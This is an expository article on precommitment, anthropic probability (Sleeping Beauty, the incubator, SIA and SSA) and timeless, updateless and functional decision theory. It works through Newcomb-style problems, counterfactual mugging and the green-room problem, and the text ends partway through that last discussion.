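# Updateless decision theory, precommitment and duplicated agents

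## Precommitment, updating and not knowing which copy one is

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual view, the agent waits until it faces a choice, considers everything it has learned, and picks the act that looks best. An agent that chooses this way sometimes does worse than one that committed itself beforehand, and it can foresee this. Timeless and updateless decision theory are two proposals for getting the benefits of precommitment without having to precommit. They are hardest to judge when the agent has been copied, or has had its memory erased between two occasions it can't tell apart, because it then has to choose without knowing which copy it is or what day it is.

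Precommitment can help an agent even when no copies are involved. The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver there stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can pay. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him, so he will not pay. He knows this when he makes the promise, and she can tell, so she leaves him in the desert. She would have driven him home if he had been disposed to keep his promises even at a cost to himself.

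*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with higher stakes. The traveller is dying, and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The fare is $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. This version is enough to define most of the subject's terms.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here the two that matter are "if I find myself in town, pay" and "if I find myself in town, keep the money". The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to possible worlds before the observations in question. If the driver is as reliable about honest promises as about lies, the traveller's prior gives 0.99 to worlds where she reads him correctly and 0.01 to worlds where she misreads him. The *policy value* is the expected utility of a policy, calculated with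 the prior:

- paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- keeping the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

In the desert, then, paying is the better policy by $979,010. *Updating* means replacing one's prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. Once in town, the traveller observes that he is there and alive, which rules out every world in which he dies. In the worlds that remain, paying leaves him $1,000 poorer and gains him nothing. So he wanted in advance to pay and now wants not to, though he still cares about the same two things, his life and his money. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means preferring one action in advance and another when the time comes, though one's basic aims have not changed.

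The usual solution is *precommitment*, an act that fixes or constrains one's later choice. If the traveller could arrange for $1,000 to go to the driver on arrival, with no way to take it back, he would have nothing left to decide in town, and she would drive him there.

Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to keep his promise. A man who knows that he never does what is worse for him knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. A resolution counts as precommitment only if something makes the person keep it. Parfit does not conclude that paying is rational. On the self-interest theory he is examining, the traveller ought to make himself trustworthy if he can, but paying later is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this inconsistency, arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably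 as though one had. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency and call it rational.

### What precommitment requires

Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources. Spelled out, it has four requirements:

1. an earlier self, who exists before the choice and can act on it;
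2. foresight of the problem, at least in outline;
3. a means of binding;
4. a bond that survives to the moment of choice.

Parfit's traveller exists beforehand and foresees the problem, but he has no means of committing himself. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, lists several means an agent might use: money in escrow, a public commitment, or physical restraint, like the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he could not swim towards the sirens. An agent with access to its own decision procedure could rewrite it. Armstrong adds that one might just resolve to be consistent and make the effort, but Parfit thinks a man who is never self-denying cannot do this.

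Copying and amnesia threaten every item on the list. If a machine builds the copies from nothing, no earlier self ever existed to bind them. If someone copies a sleeping person without warning, the earlier self existed but had no reason to prepare. A means of binding made for one person may not fit two: a deposit in escrow has one owner and a public promise one author, and after a duplication two people have an equal claim to be that owner or that author. (Rewriting one's decision procedure before the copying avoids the difficulty, because both copies inherit the new version.)

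Armstrong's principle is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences. Amnesia can remove the memory, which matters more for vows than for physical restraints, since a restraint works whether or not the agent remembers it. Less obviously, copying can introduce different preferences, because two people whose thoughts are identical may still each want the money for himself.

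### A choice made by two duplicates

Copying an agent creates problems for theories of choice even when nobody forgets anything. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her exact psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Each knows that the other reasons as she does, from the same considerations.

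Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let p be the probability she assigns to her twin cooperating. Her choice has no causal effect on her twin's, so p is the same whichever act she chooses. Cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000p and defecting has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she defects whatever p is. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

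Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about other agents' correlated choices. Cooperating would be evidence that her twin had cooperated too, which means $1,000,000, while defecting would mean $1,000, so she cooperates. This holds even if the twin is not a perfect match. If q is the probability that the twin's choice matches hers, cooperating has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q and defecting $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q, so cooperating is better news whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

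A CDT agent who could bind herself before the duplication would bind herself to cooperate, because her act would then cause what both of her successors do. EDT achieves the same result without precommitment in this case, but not in the hitchhiker problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the EDT agent, once in town, refuses to pay just as the CDT agent does. She already knows that she is safe, so learning that she was about to lose $1,000 would be bad news. Her choice in town would have been excellent evidence about the driver's behaviour if she had not already seen it. An agent can therefore take correlated choices into account and still update on what she has seen.

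### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The twins know which room is which. Without that knowledge, they would face *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which person or copy one is, or what moment it is. Philosophers mostly study it through the Sleeping Beauty problem. In *Sleeping Beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) traces the problem's name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from Arnold Zuboff, and its fame among philosophers to an exchange between Adam Elga and David Lewis.

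Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, observes that if the coin lands tails, the Monday and Tuesday wakings belong to the same possible world. Beauty could know every fact about that world and still not know what day it is. Elga mentions a formal device for such cases, the "centered" possible world, which is a possible world together with a designated individual and time.

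Beauty can still precommit on Sunday. She knows then how the experiment will run, and she will remember her decision at both wakings because the drug erases only memories formed after she fell asleep that day. According to Armstrong, she can commit her Monday and Tuesday selves to a course of action, but her Monday self cannot commit her Tuesday self, who will not remember it.

The incubator version has no counterpart to Sleeping Beauty's Sunday. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, describes an otherwise empty world in which a mindless machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one person or two, in separate dark rooms. In Armstrong's labelling, which matches Sleeping Beauty, heads means one person and tails means two, while Bostrom's labelling is the reverse. Everyone the machine creates knows the set-up. None of them has a past, so nobody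 could have made a plan on their behalf, and any benefit they get from acting as if bound must come from something other than a binding act.

### Two rules for the coin

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), one multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who have one's evidence. The observers are wakings in Beauty's case and people in the incubator, but the arithmetic is the same. Heads and tails each have a prior probability of 1/2. Heads contains one such observer, so its weight is 1/2, and tails contains two, so its weight is 1. Dividing each weight by the total of 3/2 gives heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3.

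Elga reaches 1/3 by a different argument. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, since the two wakings are alike to her. So Monday-with-tails and Tuesday-with-tails should have equal probability. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore give heads a probability of 1/2, as she would for any fair coin not yet tossed. So Monday-with-heads and Monday-with-tails should also have equal probability. The three probabilities are then equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. Only one of the three wakings occurs with heads, so her probability for heads should be 1/3.

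Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), one keeps the prior over worlds and treats oneself as a random member of a *reference class*, the set of observers among whom one might have found oneself. If the class is all the wakings in the experiment, heads has probability 1/2, and tails has 1/4 on Monday and 1/4 on Tuesday. The argument for this is that Beauty gave heads 1/2 on Sunday and was certain then that she would wake, so waking has told her nothing. Elga agrees that she learns nothing that rules out a possible world, but denies that her probability must therefore stay the same. On Sunday, what time it was had no bearing on the coin, but it does when she wakes, because the coin cannot have landed heads if today is Tuesday. He accepts the odd consequence that Beauty knows on Sunday that she will change her mind on Monday, with no new information and no lapse of reason in between. Predictable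 shifts of this kind are one way a later preference can conflict with a plan.

The two rules also give different probabilities for heads if Beauty then learns that it is Monday. Under SIA, her probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under SSA, with all the wakings in the reference class, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because she had assigned 1/2 to Monday with heads and 1/4 to Monday with tails. It seems wrong to be two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads when nobody has tossed it yet. But Bostrom has a good argument for the parallel verdict in the incubator case. Suppose the first person created has a black beard and the second, if there is one, has a white beard. A white beard would prove that the machine had made two people, so a black beard must be some evidence that it made only one. Otherwise the person's probabilities before and after looking would not cohere.

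The probability of heads depends heavily on the reference class. Bostrom replaces the white-bearded man in the second room with a rock. The person in the first room, who knows he is there, should now return to 1/2, because nobody could have found himself to be the rock. If the class also includes N other observers, the same N whichever way the coin falls, and Beauty knows she is not one of them, then a random member of the class is a waking Beauty with probability 1/(N+1) under heads and 2/(N+2) under tails. Her probability for heads is then (N+2)/(3N+4). That is 1/2 when N is 0, about 0.35 when N is 10, and practically 1/3 when N is a trillion, an example from LessWrong's wiki entry on the self-sampling assumption (2020). It is awkward that observers with no part in the experiment should change her probability for heads, especially since there is no agreed way to decide which observers to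 include.

The *minimal reference class* contains only observers who have exactly one's own evidence. In a forum post, *The questions and classes of SSA*, Armstrong picks it out as one of two natural classes; the other contains everything that has ever existed. With the minimal class, a random member is certain to have one's evidence in any world where somebody has it. The evidence therefore rules out worlds where nobody has it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Beauty gives heads 1/2 on waking. If she learns that it is Monday, the class shrinks to the Monday waking, which occurs on both heads and tails, so she still gives heads 1/2.

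| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, all wakings in the class | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row conflicts with one of three claims that, as Armstrong notes, look right but cannot all be true: Beauty should give heads 1/2 on waking, she should give it 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, and she should move from the first probability to the second by the ordinary rule for updating. SIA conflicts with the first claim, and SSA with all the wakings conflicts with the second. The minimal class gives 1/2 in both cases but breaks the ordinary rule. Before learning the day, Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, so the ordinary rule would raise heads to 2/3 on Monday. Bostrom judged in 2007 that neither the 1/3 camp nor the 1/2 camp had gained a decisive advantage.

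What Beauty should do depends on more than the probability she assigns to the coin. Armstrong points out that an EDT agent who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a CDT agent who uses SIA, so her behaviour would not show which probability she holds. What she should pay for a bet on the coin also depends on how she regards her other waking. Armstrong remarks that it is not obvious that the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three.

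Identical agents can disagree about which outcome they want. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries, and so back opposite sides. Values that refer to "me" or "now" are *indexical values*, and duplicates who have them can want different outcomes even when their thoughts are identical. The twins in their separate rooms have indexical values if each wants the money for herself, but not if both want to give it to the same charity. Copies can also come to differ in what they know. Two people fresh from the incubator know exactly the same things until the lights come on and one of them sees a white beard. Some plans may suit all the copies in the dark but stop suiting one of them at that point, and others may never have suited them all. For any case with duplicates, we therefore need to ask whether the copies have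 the same information and whether they want the same outcomes.

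## How timeless and updateless decision theory do without precommitment

Even when precommitment works, it can leave an agent worse off than it needs to be. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) borrows an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which Row moves first and Column second. If both cooperate, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. But once Row has cooperated, Column can exploit her, which gives him 4 and leaves her with 1. Row expects this and plays safe, so they get 2 each. Suppose Column can give up 0.2 of his payoff for a device that stops him from exploiting her. He then gets 2.8, which is better than 2, but he would get 3 if Row could rely on him without the device.

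Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that makes such devices unnecessary. He calls an agent *reflectively consistent* if it would not change its own decision procedure when given the chance. An agent that follows CDT is not reflectively consistent, because if it expected to meet Parfit's driver in the desert, it would rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

### Choosing the output of a computation

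Yudkowsky begins with a puzzle about two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. For each screen, you give each number a probability of 1/2. You give almost no probability, rather than 1/4, to Mongolia showing the first number while Neptune shows the second, because both machines are doing the same calculation.

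An ordinary causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, can't represent this. Once you know the physical state of both machines, the diagram treats any remaining uncertainty about one screen as independent of any remaining uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents our ignorance of a mathematical fact, not a physical cause, but for inference this ignorance works much as ignorance of a common cause would.

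*Timeless decision theory* (TDT) puts the agent's own choice into the diagram in the same way. Deliberation is a computation that takes in beliefs and aims and returns an act. The same computation may also run elsewhere: in a copy of the agent, in a simulation, or in the mind of someone who predicts the agent well. A TDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of that computation wherever it runs. In a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky writes the rule as a formula. The agent picks the action A that maximises

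Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and the box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". To work out what would follow, the agent sets the node for its computation's output to A and traces the consequences along the graph's arrows. Everything that isn't downstream of that node stays the same. A CDT agent reasons similarly but sets the node for her physical act, so in the twin case she imagines her own choice changing while her twin's stays the same.

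### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that split decision theorists into the causal and evidential camps, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the million in box B only if the prediction was that she would take that box alone.

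Before the prediction, the policy of taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the policy of taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A CDT agent who could bind herself then would commit to taking one box. Once the predictor has left, she reasons that she can't change what is in box B, so she takes both boxes and gains an extra $1,000 whatever box B holds. An EDT agent takes only box B because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000.

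Yudkowsky describes a way the predictor could make her predictions, which helps show what TDT does. Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him and run the copy in an exact duplicate of his surroundings. The copy hears a recording announcing that the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty, and then it chooses. They put the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

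Andy cannot cause anything that happened before 8 a.m. But he and his copy run the same computation on the same input, so they cannot give different answers, any more than the two calculators can (barring a hardware fault). A CDT agent in Andy's place believes that if he took only box B, he might well find it empty. For that to happen, one computation would have to return two different results, and Yudkowsky objects that the agent can know this is impossible. A TDT agent instead supposes that the computation returns "only box B", in which case the copy has given the same answer and the box holds $1,000,000. If the computation returns "both", the copy has said that too, and the agent gets $1,000. So he takes only box B. He didn't need to bind himself at 6 a.m., or even to know about the experiment before the recording played.

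EDT gets the same money here, but Yudkowsky distinguishes it from TDT with a case he calls Newcomb's soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda produces one for vanilla. The subject then picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who picked vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

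When the EDT agent faces the ice cream, chocolate looks worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla looks worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before she drinks anything, however, committing to a flavour is no evidence of which soda she will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would bind herself to eat vanilla. EDT therefore needs precommitment in a case where CDT doesn't. A TDT agent eats vanilla without being bound. She holds the experimenters' random assignment fixed because it does not depend on the output of her computation.

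Causal decision theorists are accused of changing their minds in Newcomb's problem, because they would bind themselves to taking one box before the prediction but, if not bound, would take both afterwards. They reply that this is consistent because only binding oneself beforehand causes the million to appear. Yudkowsky answers that someone who takes one box on the spot ends up exactly as rich as someone who bound herself the day before, and that the purpose of a decision is its outcome. He admits that this comes close to assuming what he is trying to prove.

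A second reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrational people. They respond that the predictor rewards a predicted choice that any agent can make, regardless of how the agent reaches it. It would be different if she paid only those who chose the alphabetically first option because it came first. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of their paper, defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. It argues that taking both is rational because it then guarantees an extra $1,000, although almost everyone who does so leaves with $1,000 and almost everyone who doesn't leaves with a million.

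Yudkowsky concedes that CDT, EDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable in one respect, because they differ over what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. But he also makes a practical argument against CDT. Suppose the predictor has filled box B on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a CDT agent treats that as the chance that it is full now. The agent would take both boxes and also accept a $100 side bet that pays five to one if box B is full, even though taking both boxes makes box B almost certain to be empty.

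### Paying the driver

The driver in the desert is another predictor. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky counts Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT handles without precommitment. The traveller in town asks what would follow if his computation returned "keep the money". The driver's reading of his face depended on that same output, so she would very probably have left him to die. If it returned "pay", she would very probably have brought him to town, so he pays.

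The EDT agent refuses to pay in town because she already knows she has arrived safely. The TDT agent also knows he has arrived, but his arrival depends on his output, so when he imagines a different output, he lets the arrival change with it. Yudkowsky asserted the result in forum posts in 2009 without spelling out this step. The step is delicate, because an agent who held fixed everything he had observed would refuse to pay for the same reason as the EDT agent.

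### Counterfactual mugging

TDT has no such escape when the agent observes something that its computation could not have affected. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives an example. Omega, the usual name in this literature for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tells you that a fair coin it has just tossed came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

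Before the coin lands, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. Nesov points out that if you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. He rules that out by having you learn of the game only after the toss.

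A TDT agent refuses to pay. His computation doesn't affect the coin, so when he supposes that the computation returns "pay", the coin still shows tails and he is $100 poorer. One could redraw the diagram so that he still affects and cares about the heads world, but nothing in TDT requires this. Yudkowsky discusses a version with larger sums. He thinks "yes" is plainly the reflectively consistent answer, but says he has no general theory that yields it. He would like to decide as though he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he does know.

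A TDT agent therefore still has a reason to precommit. Before the toss, a TDT agent who cares only about expected money would pay up to $4,950 for a reliable way to bind himself, or would rewrite his own decision procedure if he could. LessWrong's wiki entry on updateless decision theory makes the same point about CDT and EDT agents, who refuse Omega's request when it comes but would have agreed to it beforehand.

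Some people feel that paying is just a gamble on a coin that has already landed, but a symmetrical version of the problem removes the gamble. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone who ignores the other outcome, and so never pays, gets nothing. Since luck doesn't explain the difference, it is harder to attribute the payer's success to a bet that happened to look good in advance. Still, each payment considered by itself is a pure loss, so this version won't persuade anyone who thinks an act should be judged only by its own consequences.

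Like counterfactual mugging, a problem posed by a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* post gives a TDT agent a reason to switch to a different decision theory. The commenter imagines submitting a new program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT and know which decision theory the new program runs. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each TDT program has an even chance of meeting another TDT program or the new one. If the new program runs CDT and always defects, a TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and the new program gets 6. If the new program ran TDT, it would get only 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm that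 produces the decision.

### Deciding without updating

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) deals with the mugging by removing the step that causes the trouble. In the post that introduced it, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all the agent's memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S, much as a payroll program might call a routine for working out tax. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world-program that calls S with X receives Y. Any other routine that is logically guaranteed to give the same answer as S also returns Y. S chooses the output that makes the world-program run best according to the agent's preferences.

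The agent may not know which program describes the world it lives in. Dai gives it a list of candidate programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. If what the agent wants in one candidate world doesn't depend on what happens in another, its preferences reduce to a prior probability for each world and a utility for each way that world could go. When the algorithm receives X, it doesn't set the probability of any world to zero and rescale the others. It can still ignore worlds that never call it with X and don't depend on its answer in any other way, because its choice makes no difference there.

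Dai uses an urn to show that a UDT agent can learn without updating. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. Ordinary updating gives a probability of 4/9 that the second is red. A UDT agent also says 4/9, because its answer for this case affects the score only in orderings that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. For an agent with no duplicates, updating and choosing the best policy lead to the same action whenever what the agent does after an observation makes no difference in worlds where it doesn't make that observation. Omega breaks this condition, because what the agent does on tails determines what it receives on heads.

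McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the calculation into one line:

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E)

Here f is a policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs. E is a world-history, a complete account of how things might go, and the sum runs over all world-histories. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f,E) is the probability that E comes about if the agent's algorithm implements f. This probability depends on logical as well as physical connections, so the agent estimates it using what Dai calls its "mathematical intuition". EU(f) is the policy value from the introduction. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and returns f*(X) when it receives an input X.

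In the mugging, the only input that matters is Omega's request for $100, so there are two policies to compare. If Omega never errs, the table contains everything needed to apply the formula.

| World-history E | U(E) | M(pay, E) | M(refuse, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, you hand over $100 | −100 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails, you keep your money | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads, you receive $10,000 | 10,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
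| Heads, you receive nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying along the rows and adding gives EU(pay) = −50 + 5,000 = 4,950 and EU(refuse) = 0. Omega then appears and announces tails. The agent looks up the action f* assigns to this input, and pays.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability r, then paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better when r exceeds 0.505. Dai's own treatment requires only that choosing to pay make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment.

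McAllister's formula belongs to UDT1.1, the second version of the theory. UDT1, the version in Dai's 2009 post, takes the input it has received and picks the best output for that input alone. UDT1.1 first picks the best complete policy, then gives the output that policy assigns to the input. Dai made this change in 2010 because of a problem in which numbered copies have to choose different actions. Both versions give the same answer in Omega's problem, since the only choice is the one on tails.

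The next table shows which agents would want to bind themselves beforehand, given the opportunity.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | no | no | no |
| Newcomb's soda | no | yes | no | no |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | yes | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactual mugging | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Functional decision theory

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) identifies two separate insights in the work on timeless and updateless decision theory (TDT and UDT). One is *policy selection*, which means evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. The other is the use of *logical counterfactuals*, which describe what would follow if a computation had an output it does not actually have. TDT uses logical counterfactuals but still updates on observations, while UDT uses both insights.

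*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, keeps the idea that TDT and UDT share. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, as the agent and her twin do. A good predictor need not run the function if she has an accurate representation of it. They claim that their agents don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition at the moment they need it. They list Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and Dai's 2009 post among similar earlier work, and LessWrong's entry on TDT now describes FDT as TDT's replacement.

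FDT is closer to TDT than to UDT in how it evaluates its suppositions. According to a remark by Soares in the wiki entry on UDT, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs. Dai hopes instead for a method closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its own output using probabilities for mathematical facts as well as physical ones. So "FDT" is a reasonable name for the family, but an argument for one member may not apply to the others.

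### What UDT needs in place of a bond

Precommitment requires an earlier self, foresight of the problem, a way to bind the later self, and a commitment that lasts until the choice. UDT is meant to work without any of them, though it has to replace each with something else.

Updateless decision theory needs no earlier self because the prior does not have to be anyone's past opinion. A person the incubator has just created has no past, but she can still work out that the machine's coin had an even chance of landing heads and ask which policy has the highest value on that basis. She does need to keep using that prior after her observations have ruled out some of the worlds in it.

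Under UDT, an agent evaluates policies with its prior, but the theory doesn't specify how much of what the agent now knows belongs in that prior. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrates the problem with "No-mega", which appears in place of Omega and gives you $10,000 if you are the sort of person who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Once you meet Omega, you know that you haven't met No-mega, and if you may use that knowledge, you should pay. But then it's unclear why you may not also use your knowledge that the coin landed tails, in which case you should refuse.

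The agent also doesn't have to anticipate every strange bargain it might meet. It can wait until Omega turns up and then calculate what it would have wanted to do. Delaying the calculation doesn't make it easier, however. McAllister's version of the algorithm compares every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, and Dai describes his own search as brute force, for simplicity's sake.

UDT relies on identifying which processes share the agent's computation, rather than on binding the agent with escrow accounts or ropes. If Omega's prediction depends on what S returns, then S can secure the $10,000 by returning "pay", and nobody has to hold a deposit. Duplicating the agent therefore raises no question about who owns the deposit.

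Both theories need an account of what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output, and nobody has a finished one. An algorithm returns only one output on a given input, so to compare two outputs, the agent has to suppose that the algorithm returns something it logically can't. Yudkowsky accepts this and says only that the agent doesn't yet know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible. Dai leaves the matter to the "mathematical intuition" and calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one method based on graphs and another that searches for proofs. The textbook cases are easy because they stipulate an exact twin or a reliable predictor, but the theories offer much less help with two people who merely reason alike.

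That leaves the bond that has to survive. UDT has no bond, so amnesia has no vow to erase. The agent must still have the same algorithm, prior and utility function when the choice arrives, and a drug that altered any of these could change what it does. (Critics and some sympathisers suspect that this is commitment under another name, and the forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts the theory in those terms.)

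In McAllister's formula, the utility function U must apply to entire world-histories, including parts the agent will never see and histories it knows are not its own. If a world contains two people who could each correctly think "I get $1,000", that statement does not yet describe a fact about the world-history. Someone who wants money for herself must first turn that wish into a ranking of whole worlds. Dai lists translating preferences faithfully into this form as a second major open problem.

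### One algorithm in several places

Dai describes the agent as an algorithm, so a UDT agent doesn't need to know which copy it is before it acts. CDT evaluates the effects of an act by a particular person at a particular time. If she doesn't know which person she is, she must first assign a probability to each possibility. UDT starts with the algorithm S and the input X. It finds every place in each candidate world where S receives X, and works out what would happen if S returned the same output in all of them.

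For Sleeping Beauty, the input is whatever she remembers and perceives on waking. The heads world calls S with that input once and the tails world calls it twice, so her choice takes effect at one waking in the first world and at both in the second. Each world keeps its prior probability of 1/2, and she compares policies by adding up the results. She never has to decide whether today is Monday, or whether to give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. The forum post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts this more boldly: "You're all your copies at once," so you can act as if it were both days until you learn which one it is.

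One can accept the method without accepting that slogan as a claim about personal identity. There may well be a fact about which day it is, and Beauty may be curious about it, but UDT requires only that her decision not depend on knowing it. If she gets evidence about the day, that evidence becomes part of the input. Likewise, in the incubator case, two people in the dark give the same input to the same algorithm and receive the same instruction. When the lights come on and one of them sees a white beard, their inputs differ, and the same policy can assign them different actions.

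## The green-room problem: when copies update and the plan fails

While the lights are off, the people in the incubator can easily follow one policy because they all have the same information. This gets harder when each copy learns something about her own position and updates her probabilities. In 2009 Yudkowsky published a problem in which copies update this way without making any obvious mistake, but together accept a bet they would have refused in advance.

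### Twenty copies and one bet

The bet depends on a binary digit of π that you have never worked out, say the 256th. A 1 counts as heads and a 0 as tails, and you give each a probability of 1/2. A digit of π is the same in every branch of the universe, whereas someone might argue that a quantum coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others. While you sleep, an experimenter makes twenty copies of you. On heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed.

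The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they all say yes. You care equally about all the copies, and a dollar is worth the same to each of them.

Suppose you wake in a green room. Eighteen copies in twenty see green on heads, and only two in twenty on tails, so your probability for heads rises to 90%. If the bet goes ahead on heads, the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. On tails they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. The others in green rooms are thinking exactly what you are thinking, so you assume that they will answer as you do. Saying yes is then worth

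0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

and saying no is worth nothing, so you say yes. But before you went to sleep, the policy of saying yes in a green room was worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

You would have paid up to $20 to stop your copies from accepting. This is dynamic inconsistency again, and Yudkowsky argued from it that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop its future copies from updating on the colour of their rooms.

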